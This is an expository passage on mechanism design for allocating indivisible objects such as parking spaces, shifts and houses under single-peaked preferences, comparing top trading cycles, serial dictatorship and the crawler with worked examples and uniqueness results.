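# Allocating indivisible objects under single-peaked preferences: efficiency and strategy-proofness

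## The allocation problem and the single-peaked assumption

An object allocation problem arises when several people must each receive exactly one indivisible object and no money changes hands, as when neighbours share out the parking spaces on their street or nurses divide up the week's shifts. Economists and computer scientists look for a rule, a fixed procedure that turns people's reported preferences into an assignment, and study which good properties one rule can have at once. Often the objects have an order that everyone recognises, such as position along the street or starting time. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite object and likes the others less the farther they lie from it in either direction. Assuming such preferences changes which rules are possible.

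Three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cleo, share three parking spaces numbered 1, 2 and 3 from west to east. An allocation gives each neighbour a different space, so there are six allocations. In general there are n agents, n objects and n! allocations. Each agent ranks all the objects without ties and cares only about the one she gets, so Ana does not mind who parks next to her. A rule is a function from the agents' reported rankings to an allocation, and its domain is the set of rankings that agents may have and report.

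The problem comes in two versions. In the object reallocation problem, also known as a housing market, each agent already owns one object, her endowment, and the rule redistributes these objects. *The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026) gives the examples of parking spaces along a street and workers who exchange assigned shifts of equal length. In the object allocation problem, no agent individually owns an object at the start. *The Crawler* (Tamura and Hosseini, 2019) describes the objects as collectively owned by the agents.

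### Efficiency, ownership and honesty

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. Suppose Ana holds space 1 and prefers 2, while Ben holds 2 and prefers 1. This allocation is inefficient because a swap would help both. Efficiency is a weak standard. If all three neighbours rank the spaces the same way, all six allocations are efficient, because any change that helps one neighbour hurts another.

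Individual rationality applies only when agents have endowments. It requires that no agent receive an object she likes less than her own. If Ben owns space 1 and likes it best, a rule that gives it to Ana violates individual rationality, no matter how much Ana wants it.

A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can get a better object by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many sensible-looking rules are not strategy-proof. One such rule gives each space to someone who ranks it first, breaking ties alphabetically, then repeats this for the remaining people and spaces using second choices, then third. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank the spaces 1, 2, 3, and Cleo ranks them 2, 1, 3. Ana gets space 1, Cleo gets space 2, and Ben gets space 3, his worst. If Ben had claimed that space 2 was his favourite, he would have won the tie-break against Cleo and got space 2 instead.

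That rule always picks an allocation that is efficient for the rankings people report, but if the reports are false, the allocation may be inefficient for their true rankings. Because the rule "everyone keeps her endowment" ignores the reports, it is strategy-proof and individually rational, but it also leaves obvious swaps undone. So neither efficiency nor strategy-proofness implies the other. Whether one rule can have both is a separate question, and it is easy to answer here.

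### Serial dictatorship

A serial dictatorship fixes an order of the agents in advance. The first agent gets her favourite object, the second gets his favourite among those left, and so on. With the rankings above and the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Ana gets space 1, Ben gets 2 and Cleo gets 3. With the order Cleo, Ben, Ana, Cleo gets space 2, Ben gets 1 and Ana gets 3.

The rule is efficient. Suppose another allocation made one agent better off and nobody worse off. The first agent in the order whose object changes could have chosen her new object, because everyone ahead of her has the same object in both allocations. She chose one she liked more, so the change makes her worse off, which contradicts the supposition.

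It is also strategy-proof. The objects left when an agent's turn comes depend only on the people ahead of her. Her own report determines only which of these objects she receives, and reporting truthfully gets her the one she likes best.

Neither argument depends on what the rankings look like, so serial dictatorship is efficient and strategy-proof on every domain of strict rankings, single-peaked or not. (The situation is much worse in voting, as discussed below.) The two properties therefore do not conflict by themselves, and conflict arises only when further requirements are added.

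One such demand is individual rationality, which requires that no agent receive an object they like less than the one they already own. Serial dictatorship can violate this because it ignores ownership. If Ben owns space 1 and Ana chooses first, she may take it and leave him with something worse. Top trading cycles, in which agents trade their endowments around closed cycles, is individually rational as well as efficient and strategy-proof.

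Equal treatment is harder to get. If Ana and Ben report the same ranking, they must still receive different spaces, and both agree on who did better. Every rule without lotteries therefore contains some way of breaking such ties, as Feng and Coreno (2024) observe in *Breaking Ties among Equals*. They call the tie-breaking consistent if, whenever the same two people report identical rankings, the same one does better. They show that when there are as many objects as agents and all rankings are allowed, only serial dictatorships are both consistent and strategy-proof. Lotteries can give people with identical rankings equal chances, though this weakens the other properties.

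The last requirement is that participants can see for themselves that honesty is safe. Serial dictatorship meets this requirement well if the organiser calls people up one at a time and lets them choose. Rules that protect endowments usually need more explanation. Economists use a condition stricter than strategy-proofness, called obvious strategy-proofness, to identify the rules under which participants can easily see that honesty is safe.

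### Single-peaked rankings

The objects, in their shared order, are o₁ < o₂ < … < oₙ. An agent's ranking is single-peaked if she has a favorite object p, called the peak, and of any two objects on the same side of p, she prefers the one closer to p. In symbols, she prefers o′ to o whenever o < o′ ≤ p or p ≤ o′ < o.

The definition does not restrict how Ana compares spaces on opposite sides of her peak. If there are five spaces and her peak is space 3, she may prefer 2 to 4 or 4 to 2. She could also rank them 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 because she dislikes walking back from the west. The definition depends only on the order of the spaces, not on the distances between them.

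*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a survey by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), gives two equivalent descriptions of a single-peaked ranking that are often easier to use. The first is that among any three objects, the agent never ranks last the one that lies between the other two on the line. The second is that for every k, her k best objects are consecutive on the line.

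Only 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n! possible rankings of n objects are single-peaked. We can count them by building a ranking from the bottom up. The last place must go to one of the two end objects, since any object between them would rank below objects on both sides of it. The next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until a single object is left. This gives n − 1 choices with two options each.

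| Objects | All strict rankings | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 |

For three spaces, the four single-peaked rankings are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1. The other two, 1-3-2 and 3-1-2, are excluded because they put the middle space last. The same construction gives a quick way to collect preferences, which is to ask the agent repeatedly which of the two remaining end spaces she likes less and cross it off. A ranking of five spaces takes four questions.

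The single-peaked assumption comes from the theory of voting. The economist Duncan Black introduced it in 1948 for decisions about a quantity, such as a tax rate, where a voter who wants 20 per cent would hardly prefer 70 per cent to 40. Under this assumption, majority votes cannot form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also no longer applies. It shows that, with three or more alternatives and all rankings allowed, dictatorship is the only strategy-proof voting rule under which every alternative can win. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median of the voters' peaks is also strategy-proof. A voter whose peak lies to the left of the median can move the median only by reporting a peak to its right, which pushes the outcome farther from her own peak. In 1980, Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules of this kind that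 treat voters alike and choose efficiently. Each takes the median of the voters' peaks together with some fixed extra votes, one fewer than there are voters.

None of these rules carries over directly to parking spaces, because a vote produces one outcome that everyone shares, and three neighbours cannot all park in the median space. Perhaps that is why the single-peaked assumption took so long to reach the exchange of objects. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, still argued for it, with T-shirts and storage devices as examples where each person has an ideal size and people differ over whether too large is better than too small. The economist Sophie Bade, working independently on markets for houses ordered by size, called it "a novel assumption in the matching context" in *Matching with single-peaked preferences* (2018).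 The assumption was new to the trading of owned objects, but not to matching as a whole. Bartholdi and Trick had used single-peaked preferences for pairing roommates in 1986, and Kasajima (2012), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible goods with single-peaked preferences*, had applied them to lotteries over objects. One of his examples was university parking spaces in a line.

The single-peaked assumption is plausible when one feature dominates and everyone sees it the same way, as with otherwise identical parking spaces or shifts that differ only in start time. It seems less plausible for offices that differ in size, floor and noise, because people weigh several features and no single order captures them. Even when the objects have a clear order, one person's preferences may not be single-peaked. A nurse with an afternoon class, for example, may be happy with the early or late shift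 but dread the one in between. Under single-peaked preferences, only the two objects at the ends of the order can be anyone's last choice, which gives a quick check for a whole group. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a different least favourite parking space, no ordering of the spaces can make all their preferences single-peaked.

Elkind and colleagues expect real preference data to be exactly single-peaked only rarely, though the studies they cite find some data sets that come close, typically those with few alternatives. That evidence does not come from parking or shift exchanges, so it is only a rough guide here. A designer should still take it seriously, because the rule has to fix the order in advance and accepts only reports that fit it. The nurse whose preferences have a valley therefore cannot report them truthfully, and the strategy-proofness guarantee does not cover her.

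### What a smaller domain changes

Strategy-proofness is a set of conditions, one for each combination of a profile (one true ranking for each agent), an agent and a possible lie. With three agents and all six rankings allowed, there are 216 profiles, three agents and five possible lies for each, which makes 3,240 conditions. If only the four single-peaked rankings are allowed, there are 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 conditions, all of them among the original 3,240. A rule that is strategy-proof when all rankings are allowed is therefore also strategy-proof when only single-peaked rankings are. The same holds for efficiency and individual rationality, because they are also conditions that a rule meets profile by profile.

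Dropping the 2,664 conditions allows new rules. A rule that some agent could have manipulated by reporting a ranking like 1-3-2, or that only an agent with such a ranking would have wanted to manipulate, may now be strategy-proof. The median rule in voting is an example. How many new rules become possible depends on which rankings remain as well as on their number. Single-dipped preferences, where each agent has a least favourite object and likes the others more the farther they lie from it, are single-peaked preferences reversed, so there are equally many of them. Yet strategy-proof voting rules on the single-dipped domain can choose between at most two alternatives.

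If no rule has certain properties on a small domain, then none has them on a larger domain that contains it, because a rule that worked on the larger domain would also work on the smaller one. But an impossibility proved for all rankings may no longer hold when the domain is restricted. Kasajima writes that "axioms have less force" on restricted domains, although the impossibility he studied, which involves equal treatment, still holds for four or more agents.

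A uniqueness theorem shows that only one rule, or one family of rules, has a given set of properties. It can fail on the single-peaked domain because other rules may have those properties there. The properties can also become less restrictive. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that without endowments the serial dictatorships are the only rules that are strategy-proof, non-bossy (nobody can change another agent's object without changing her own) and neutral (the names of the objects don't matter). But swapping the names of spaces 1 and 2 turns the single-peaked ranking 3-2-1 into 3-1-2, which the domain excludes, so neutrality restricts the rules very little.

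More often the proof breaks. A typical uniqueness proof changes the agents' reports one at a time, using specially chosen rankings that determine the rule's outcome, and it fails if the domain excludes those rankings. Bade found this problem in the standard uniqueness theorem for top trading cycles. A uniqueness theorem that fails on one restricted domain may still hold on another. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains*, examined a newer characterisation of top trading cycles, which replaces efficiency with the requirement that no two agents could do better by exchanging their endowments. When all rankings are allowed, top trading cycles is the only rule that satisfies this requirement, individual rationality and strategy-proofness. On the single-peaked domain, another rule also satisfies all three whenever there are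 at least three agents, while on the single-dipped domain uniqueness holds even without strategy-proofness.

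## Top trading cycles, and why it stops being the only rule

Top trading cycles (TTC) is the standard rule for reallocating objects that people already own. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Each agent points to the owner of her favourite object, who may be herself. Because there are finitely many agents, following the pointing from any agent eventually leads back to someone already visited. So at least one cycle exists, and no two cycles overlap, because each agent points to only one person. Everyone in a cycle takes the object of the person she points to and leaves. The remaining agents then point to the owners of their favourites among the remaining objects, and this repeats until everyone has left.

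Suppose Ana owns space 1, Ben owns space 2 and Cleo owns space 3. Ana ranks the spaces 3, 2, 1, while Ben and Cleo both rank them 1, 2, 3. Ana points to Cleo, and both Ben and Cleo point to Ana. Ana and Cleo form a cycle, so they swap. Ben is the only one left, so he keeps space 2. Ana and Cleo get their first choices, and Ben gets his second.

TTC is efficient for much the same reason as serial dictatorship. Agents who leave in the first round get their favourite objects, those who leave in the second get their favourites among the rest, and so on. The rule is also individually rational. An agent's own object stays in the market until she leaves, because it can only be traded in a cycle that includes her. She can therefore always point to herself, so she never ends up with an object she likes less than her own.

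Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that TTC is strategy-proof. An agent who reports honestly leaves in some round. The people who left in earlier rounds form a group, and each of them prefers the object they got to everything owned outside the group, so they point only to one another until they leave. Whatever the agent reports, she cannot join a cycle with any of them, so she cannot get their objects. By reporting honestly, she gets the best of all the other objects. In the example, Ben would like space 1, but Ana and Cleo point to each other whatever he reports.

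TTC keeps these properties on any smaller domain, including the single-peaked one. Its allocation is also in the core, which means that no group could trade its own endowments among its members and make some better off and none worse off. Roth and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1977 that this allocation is the only one in the core when rankings are strict.

### Ma's theorem

In 1994 Jinpeng Ma proved that when the domain contains every ranking, TTC is the only rule that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. Several economists have since shortened the proof. The version here is close to Bade's, and it works by having the people in a cycle report their own endowments as their second choices.

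Take any rule with the three properties, any set of rankings, and a cycle that forms in the first round of TTC. Change the ranking of each person in the cycle so that her favourite stays first and her endowment comes second. Individual rationality now leaves each of them only two possible objects, her favourite and her endowment. If one person keeps her endowment, the person who wanted it must keep his own, and so on around the cycle. This means either they all trade or none of them does. Efficiency rules out the second case, so the rule must carry out the cycle.

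We now restore the true rankings one person at a time. The first person could get her favourite by reporting her altered ranking, as just shown, so a strategy-proof rule must also give it to her when she reports her true one. This takes away the endowment of the next person in the cycle. His ranking is still altered, so individual rationality requires that he get his favourite, and the same reasoning applies around the rest of the cycle. The argument also works as we restore more rankings. Anyone whose ranking has been restored could get her favourite by reporting the altered one, so strategy-proofness ensures that she gets it, and individual rationality ensures that those whose rankings are still altered get theirs. The rule therefore still carries out the cycle once all the true rankings are restored.

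This argument holds whatever the agents outside the cycle report, so we can remove the cycle's members and their objects and apply it to the next TTC cycle. Repeating this for every cycle shows that the rule is TTC.

### Where the proof fails on a line

The cycle in the example consists of Ana and Cleo, so the proof requires Ana to report 3, 1, 2 and Cleo to report 1, 3, 2. These are the two rankings that single-peakedness rules out.

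Two allocations in the example are efficient and individually rational. One is the TTC allocation. The other gives Ana space 3, Ben space 1 and Cleo space 2, which is better for Ben and worse for Cleo than the TTC allocation.

Suppose every ranking is available and a rule with Ma's three properties picks the second allocation. If Cleo reports 1, 3, 2 instead, individual rationality means she gets space 1 or space 3. She cannot get space 1, because she would then gain by lying, so she gets space 3 and Ana does not. If Ana, whose true ranking is still 3, 2, 1, now also reports 3, 1, 2, she must get space 3 or space 1. She cannot get space 3, because she too would gain by lying, so she gets space 1. Everyone now has her own endowment, although Ana and Cleo would both gain by swapping. The rule is therefore inefficient at these reports, which contradicts the assumption that it is efficient.

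Single-peakedness rules out the two rankings needed for the lies, so no contradiction follows. The crawler, the first known alternative to TTC on this domain, selects the second allocation.

Part of Ma's argument still holds when preferences are single-peaked. The top two objects in a single-peaked ranking are always next to each other, so an agent can rank her endowment second if it lies next to her favourite. If two agents own neighbouring objects and each likes the other's best, every rule with the three properties must let them swap. After some objects have been assigned, the same holds for objects that are neighbours among those that remain. Other rules can differ from top trading cycles when the traded objects are farther apart on the line, or when the trade involves three or more agents.

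### The top-two condition

Goel and Tamura (2026) show in *TTC Domains* that TTC is the only efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule on a restricted domain, as in Ma's theorem, if and only if the domain meets the top-two condition. This condition applies to every subset of the objects and every two objects a and b in it. If, within that subset, some ranking in the domain puts a first and some ranking puts b first, then the domain must also contain a ranking with a first and b second and another with b first and a second.

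A domain with the three rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 2-1-3 meets the condition. Only objects 1 and 2 come first among all three, and the domain has a ranking with 1 first and 2 second (1-2-3) and one with 2 first and 1 second (2-1-3). If we replace 2-1-3 with 1-3-2, the condition fails because no ranking has 2 first and 1 second. The condition must also hold within subsets because TTC removes objects as it runs. The rankings 1-2-3-4, 1-3-2-4, 2-1-4-3 and 2-4-3-1 satisfy it for the full set, but once object 2 is removed, objects 1 and 4 can each come first while no ranking has 4 first and 1 second.

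The condition is sufficient because it guarantees the only kind of ranking that the proof of Ma's theorem needs, with an agent's favourite object first and her endowment second. In a TTC cycle, each agent ranks the next agent's object first, and the previous agent ranks her endowment first. Her favourite and her endowment therefore each come first in some ranking, so the condition applies to them.

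Goel and Tamura also prove a stronger version, in which pair efficiency replaces efficiency. Pair efficiency requires only that no two agents both prefer the object the other received. Özgün Ekici had proved this version in 2024 for the case where agents can rank the objects in any order. The proof needs an extra step, because three agents can all benefit from a three-way trade even when no two of them want to swap.

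Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo own spaces 1, 2 and 3. Ana wants 2, Ben wants 3 and Cleo wants 1, and each ranks their own space second. Suppose first that Ana instead reports 3 first and 1 second. Ben cannot get 3, because Cleo would then have to get 1 and Ana would get 2, which she now ranks below her own space. So Ben keeps 2, and pair efficiency makes Ana and Cleo swap. Now suppose Ana reports 2 first and 3 second. She could get 3 with her previous report, so strategy-proofness requires that she get 2 or 3. If she got 3, Ben would keep 2 and they would want to swap, which would violate pair efficiency, so she gets 2. When she returns to ranking 2 first and 1 second, strategy-proofness again gives her 2, and individual rationality then gives Ben 3 and Cleo 1. Every ranking Ana, Ben and Cleo report in this argument has two spaces from the cycle on top, so the top-two condition guarantees that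 all these rankings are allowed.

On any domain that all agents share, the two versions therefore either both hold or both fail. If agents have different domains, one can hold without the other. In one of Goel and Tamura's examples, Ana can report only 1-2-3 or 2-1-3, Ben only 2-3-1 or 3-2-1, and Cleo only 3-1-2 or 1-3-2. No two of them ever want to swap spaces, so the rule that everyone keeps her endowment is pair efficient. But it is inefficient when all three would gain from a three-way trade.

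### A different rule whenever the condition fails

For every domain that fails the condition, Goel and Tamura construct a rule other than TTC that has Ma's three properties. Suppose some rankings put space 1 first and others put space 3 first, but none puts space 1 first and space 3 second. Then Cleo, who owns space 3, cannot rank it second when she most wants space 1, which Ana owns.

The new rule follows TTC except when Ana and Cleo each want the other's space most and, with Cleo's space set aside, no group of the remaining agents wants to trade only among themselves. In that case, Ana still gets Cleo's space, but Cleo gets her second choice. The owner of that second choice gets his favourite among all the spaces except Cleo's, the owner of that space does the same, and so on until someone takes Ana's space. One longer cycle therefore replaces the swap between Ana and Cleo.

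In the example, Ben is the only other agent. With space 3 set aside, his favourite is Ana's space rather than his own, so the exception applies. Ana gets space 3, Cleo gets 2 and Ben gets 1, as under the crawler. The rule differs from TTC only at this profile, out of the 64 single-peaked profiles possible with three agents.

Cleo cannot gain by lying, even though TTC would have given her space 1. When the other agents' reports make the exception possible, she always gets the space she reports as her favourite among all except Ana's, and her report cannot change which spaces are available to her. Individual rationality holds because she gets her second choice and ranks her own space third or lower. The allocation is also efficient. The only space Cleo would prefer is Ana's, and the agent who gets it could do better only with Cleo's original space. Ana has that space and likes it best.

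If the condition fails only within a smaller set of objects, Goel and Tamura apply this rule to the owners of those objects when everyone else prefers her own endowment to every object in the set. Otherwise, they use TTC.

Longer cycles can help many agents. Goel and Tamura describe a profile in which TTC gives two agents their first choices and everyone else a second choice. If the domain lacks the right pair of top choices, their rule gives every agent but one a first choice. With ten agents, nine would get their first choices instead of two. This is a good reason to look for alternatives to TTC, although the agent who loses out could have had her first choice through a simple swap.

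### Which domains pass

The domains that Goel and Tamura classify include the circular domain and partial-agreement domains. In the circular domain, the objects lie around a circle, and each agent ranks them by starting at her favourite and going all the way round in either direction. In a partial-agreement domain, all agents agree on certain comparisons but may disagree about the rest. Goel and Tamura give the example of kidney exchange, where patients might all prefer a younger donor's kidney to an older donor's.

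| Domain | Which objects can be the top two | Is TTC the only rule? |
|---|---|---|
| All rankings | Any two, in either order | Yes |
| Single-dipped | In any subset, the two end objects, in either order | Yes |
| Partial agreement | In any subset, any two objects that no other object beats by common agreement | Yes |
| Single-peaked, at least three objects | Only neighbours, though any object can come first | No |
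| Circular, at least four objects | Only neighbours on the circle, though any object can come first | No |
| All rankings except those with a first and b second | Any two except a and b in that order | No, with at least three objects |

With ten objects, the domain in the last row leaves out only one ranking in ninety, yet TTC is no longer the only rule. No larger domain allows a second rule, because every domain that fails the condition is contained in a domain of this kind. At the other extreme, a domain with a single ranking satisfies the condition, because individual rationality alone then requires everyone to keep her endowment.

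The single-dipped result was known before the general theorem. Yuki Tamura proved in 2023 that Ma's theorem holds on that domain, and Xinquan Hu and Jun Zhang showed in 2024 that pair efficiency can replace efficiency there. The three people in the example could appear in either domain, because the rankings 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 are each both single-peaked and single-dipped. The domains differ in which false rankings people can report. Ana's 3, 1, 2 and Cleo's 1, 3, 2 are single-dipped but not single-peaked, so the argument that ruled out the second allocation works again on the single-dipped domain.

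Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, replaced strategy-proofness in Hu and Zhang's theorem with a condition on groups. It requires that no group can improve its best or worst possible outcomes by lying jointly when its members do not know what others will report. This condition neither implies strategy-proofness nor follows from it. TTC is still the only rule on the single-dipped domain that satisfies it together with individual rationality and pair efficiency. Doi and colleagues also show that the single-agent version of the condition is far too weak to give this result, because every individually rational and pair-efficient rule satisfies it on both the single-peaked and single-dipped domains.

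### Trades that two owners could make themselves

The second allocation in the example has a drawback. Ana gets Cleo's space, but Cleo gets Ben's. If Ana and Cleo instead swapped their endowments, Ana would be just as well off and Cleo would be better off. An allocation is pair rational if no two agents could swap their endowments so that one is better off than under the allocation and the other is no worse off.

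Pair rationality differs from pair efficiency, which concerns the objects people have after the rule has run. The second allocation is pair efficient, since Ana and Ben already have their favourites, but it is not pair rational. Ekici and Yenmez (2026) point out in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* that individual and pair rationality together are the core requirement applied only to groups of one or two people. The uniqueness theorem mentioned earlier, for pair rationality on the domain of all rankings, comes from the same paper.

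The crawler is not pair rational, so it cannot serve as a counterexample to this theorem on the single-peaked domain. Ekici and Yenmez therefore built another rule in their paper on ordered objects. With three agents, it follows TTC unless all three form one cycle in the first round, in which case two of them swap and the third keeps her endowment.

Suppose Ana wants space 2, Ben wants 3 and Cleo wants 1. Single-peakedness then fixes Ben's ranking as 3, 2, 1, with his endowment second, and Cleo's as 1, 2, 3, with her endowment last. Ana's can be either 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1.

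If Ana's ranking is 2, 1, 3, Ben and Cleo swap and Ana keeps space 1. Ben gets his first choice, and Ana and Cleo get their second choices. If Ana's ranking is 2, 3, 1, Ana and Cleo swap and Ben keeps space 2. Cleo gets her first choice, and Ana and Ben get their second choices. The rule treats a cycle in the other direction as the mirror image of this one.

Ana would rather have space 2 in both cases, but she can't get it by lying. If she reverses her second and third choices, she gets her true last choice. If she names a different favourite, she gets that object. In general, whether an agent in such a cycle gets her first choice depends only on where the other two rank their endowments, which she can't control.

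The allocations are also pair rational. In the first case, Ana would like to exchange endowments with Ben, but he would have to give up space 3 for space 1, his last choice. Exchanging endowments with Cleo would give Ana space 3, her last choice. With more than three agents, Ekici and Yenmez use this rule for the first three when all the others already own their favourites, and use TTC otherwise.

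This rule is useful only as a counterexample to the uniqueness theorem, since whenever it differs from TTC, TTC gives all three agents their first choices. With three agents, adding efficiency to individual and pair rationality would make TTC the only rule again, even without strategy-proofness, because efficiency requires exactly the three-way trades that this rule excludes.

The rule never has more than two people trade together, which might matter in practice. Organisers of kidney exchanges avoid large trades because they are hard to arrange. Ekici and Yenmez's earlier theorem implies that, when agents can have any ranking, no rule with this limit satisfies strategy-proofness, individual rationality and pair rationality, since TTC sometimes needs everyone to trade in one cycle. With three agents and single-peaked preferences, the limit is compatible with these properties, but efficiency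 is lost.

On the single-dipped domain, by contrast, individual rationality and pair rationality leave only the TTC allocation at every profile, even without strategy-proofness. Every agent's favourite is one of the two end objects, so everyone points to one of the two people who own them. If an end owner likes her own object best, individual rationality requires that she keep it. If the two end owners want each other's objects, pair rationality requires that they swap. No other cycle can form. Once these people have left, the remaining preferences are still single-dipped, so the same reasoning applies to the new ends.

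Tamura's theorem and Hu and Zhang's need strategy-proofness because efficiency and individual rationality alone don't exclude the second allocation in the example. Excluding it requires either an argument about agents misreporting their preferences or a condition like pair rationality.

Ekici and Yenmez also found that pair rationality cannot be weakened much on this domain. When every ranking is available, conditions on agents' first and second choices alone can replace it. Under single-dipped preferences with at least four agents, a second strategy-proof and individually rational rule also meets these conditions. If the two end owners want each other's objects, they swap and everyone between them keeps her endowment. Otherwise, the rule follows TTC. The agents in the middle may miss useful trades, but their objects are never anyone's first choice, so the weaker conditions do little to protect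 those trades.

### A family of rules

The crawler and Goel and Tamura's rule are two of many exceptions. Liu (2018), in *A large class of strategy-proof exchange rules with single-peaked preferences*, described a family of rules that are strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational on the single-peaked domain. The designer decides which objects people may trade at each step, and this choice may depend on earlier trades.

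Huang and Tian (2024), in *Matching within Limited Distance*, describe the procedure in detail. First, anyone who holds her favourite among the remaining objects leaves with it, and this repeats until nobody left holds her favourite. The designer then opens a block of neighbouring objects, and the people who hold them run TTC within the block. What they receive becomes their endowment for the next step. The procedure ends after a step in which the designer opens all the remaining objects.

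The choice of the first block can decide who gets what. If the designer opens spaces 1 and 2 first, Ana and Ben swap, and Ben leaves with his favourite. Ana now holds space 2 and wants 3, while Cleo holds 3 and prefers 2, so they swap when the designer opens both. This gives the second allocation, with Ben in space 1 and Cleo in space 2. If the designer opens spaces 2 and 3 first, Ben prefers to keep 2 and nothing changes. When all three spaces open, Ana and Cleo swap, as under TTC. Both results are efficient and nobody can gain by lying in either case, but the designer's choice determines whether Ben or Cleo gets space 1, which they both want. Liu sees this flexibility as useful for designers with particular requirements.

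Huang and Tian instead limit trade by letting an agent point only to the owners of the r nearest remaining objects on each side of the one she holds. She points to the owner of her favourite among these, trades if a cycle forms, and then looks again from her new position. She must keep pointing to the same person until that person trades, which Huang and Tian describe as critical for strategy-proofness. With r = 1 the rule gives the same allocations as the crawler, and when r is large enough for everyone to see the whole line, it is TTC. Intermediate values can give allocations that differ from both. In one of their examples, each agent i owns object i, agents 1, 2 and 3 rank the objects 4, 3, 2, 1, and agent 4 ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4.

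| Distance r | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Agent 4 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crawler) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 (TTC) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Agent 4 gets her favourite every time. The distance determines which of the other three gets object 4, the one they all want most.

All of Huang and Tian's fixed-distance rules are group strategy-proof, which means that no group can lie together so that one member gains and none loses. Some of Liu's rules lack this property. In Huang and Tian's counterexample, the designer first opens objects 2, 3 and 4 if agent 1 is still present, but only 3 and 4 if she has already left. If agent 1 falsely claims that object 1 is her favourite, she leaves with it early, and the designer opens only 3 and 4. Agent 3 then trades directly with agent 4 and gets her favourite, object 4, instead of keeping object 3. Agent 1 gets object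 1 whether or not she lies, so a friend or a small bribe could persuade her to do it.

Neither family contains the other. Huang and Tian define a broader class that includes both, but they leave open whether any efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rules exist beyond their neighbourhood rules. Goel and Tamura establish when rules other than TTC have these properties, but also leave the general structure of those rules to future research.

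## The crawler: a second rule for objects on a line

An agent who wants to move left along a line often has to pass agents who want to move right. In that case, the crawler lets her jump to the object she likes best while each agent she passes shifts one place right, so everyone involved gains. Bade described the rule for houses ordered by size, but it works for any objects over which preferences are single-peaked.

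At the start, every agent holds her endowment. Each step then has three parts:

1. Go along the line from left to right and stop at the first agent who does not want to move right. Her favourite among the remaining objects is either the one she holds or one to its left.
2. She takes this favourite and leaves.
3. If she took an object to her left, the agent who held it moves to the next remaining object on the right, and so does everyone between that agent and the place she has just vacated.

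The steps repeat until everyone has left. The search in part 1 always finds someone, because the agent at the right-hand end has no remaining objects to her right. It takes only one comparison per agent. If an agent with single-peaked preferences likes the next remaining object on her right better than the one she holds, her favourite lies to the right; otherwise, her favourite is the one she holds or lies to the left.

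In Bade's example, seven agents own houses 1 to 7, with agent 1 in house 1 and so on. Agent 2 likes her own house best, agent 4 wants house 6, agent 6 wants house 3 and agent 7 wants house 5. Agents 1, 3 and 5 all want house 7. The table shows which agent occupies each remaining house at the start of each step.

| Step | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | House 4 | House 5 | House 6 | House 7 | Who leaves |
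|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Agent 2, with house 2 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Agent 6, with house 3 |
| 3 | 1 | – | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Agent 7, with house 5 |
| 4 | 1 | – | – | 3 | – | 4 | 5 | Agent 4, with house 6 |
| 5 | 1 | – | – | 3 | – | – | 5 | Agent 5, with house 7 |
| 6 | 1 | – | – | 3 | – | – | – | Agent 3, with house 4 |
| 7 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Agent 1, with house 1 |

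In step 2, agents 1, 3, 4 and 5 all want to move right, so the search stops at agent 6. She takes house 3, and agents 3, 4 and 5 each move one house to the right. In step 3, agent 7 takes house 5 in the same way, and agents 4 and 5 move right again. They are now in houses 6 and 7, the houses they wanted, and nobody moves in the remaining steps.

Five of the seven agents get their first choices under the crawler, compared with four under TTC. Under TTC, agents 5 and 7 swap first, and agent 3, who can no longer have house 7, then swaps with agent 6. Agent 3 therefore gets house 6 instead of house 4, agent 4 keeps house 4, and the other five agents get the same houses as under the crawler.

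### Who gains and who loses

The three neighbours from the previous section are a smaller example of the difference. Ana ranks the spaces 3, 2, 1, and Ben and Cleo both rank them 1, 2, 3. Ana wants to move right, so the search passes her and stops at Ben, who takes space 1, and Ana moves to space 2. She still wants to move right, so the search goes on to Cleo. Cleo's favourite is gone, so she takes space 2, and Ana moves to space 3.

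Under the crawler, Ana gets her first choice, as under TTC, but space 1 goes to Ben because his space is closer to it than Cleo's. Cleo gets space 1 under TTC because she owns the space that Ana wants and can offer it in return. More generally, if two agents have the same favourite and both own objects to the right of it, the one who is farther away never gets it under the crawler. Agents stay in the same order along the line until they leave, so the search always reaches the nearer one first.

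Cleo would have done better by swapping with Ana, so the crawler is not pair rational and its allocation here is outside the core. With a fourth neighbour, both members of such a pair can do worse than by swapping. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan own spaces 1 to 4 in that order, Ana and Cleo rank them 4, 3, 2, 1, and Ben and Dan rank them 1, 2, 3, 4. The crawler gives Ben space 1, Dan space 2, Ana space 3 and Cleo space 4. Ana and Dan get their second choices, although each owns the other's first choice.

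Ana and Dan therefore have a reason to trade privately before the organiser applies the rule. If they do, each will own their favourite space and keep it. Fujinaka and Wakayama proved in 2018 that no two agents can both gain from such a trade under TTC. An organiser who uses the crawler may need to record ownership before announcing the exchange, or accept that some pairs will trade first.

### Efficiency and individual rationality

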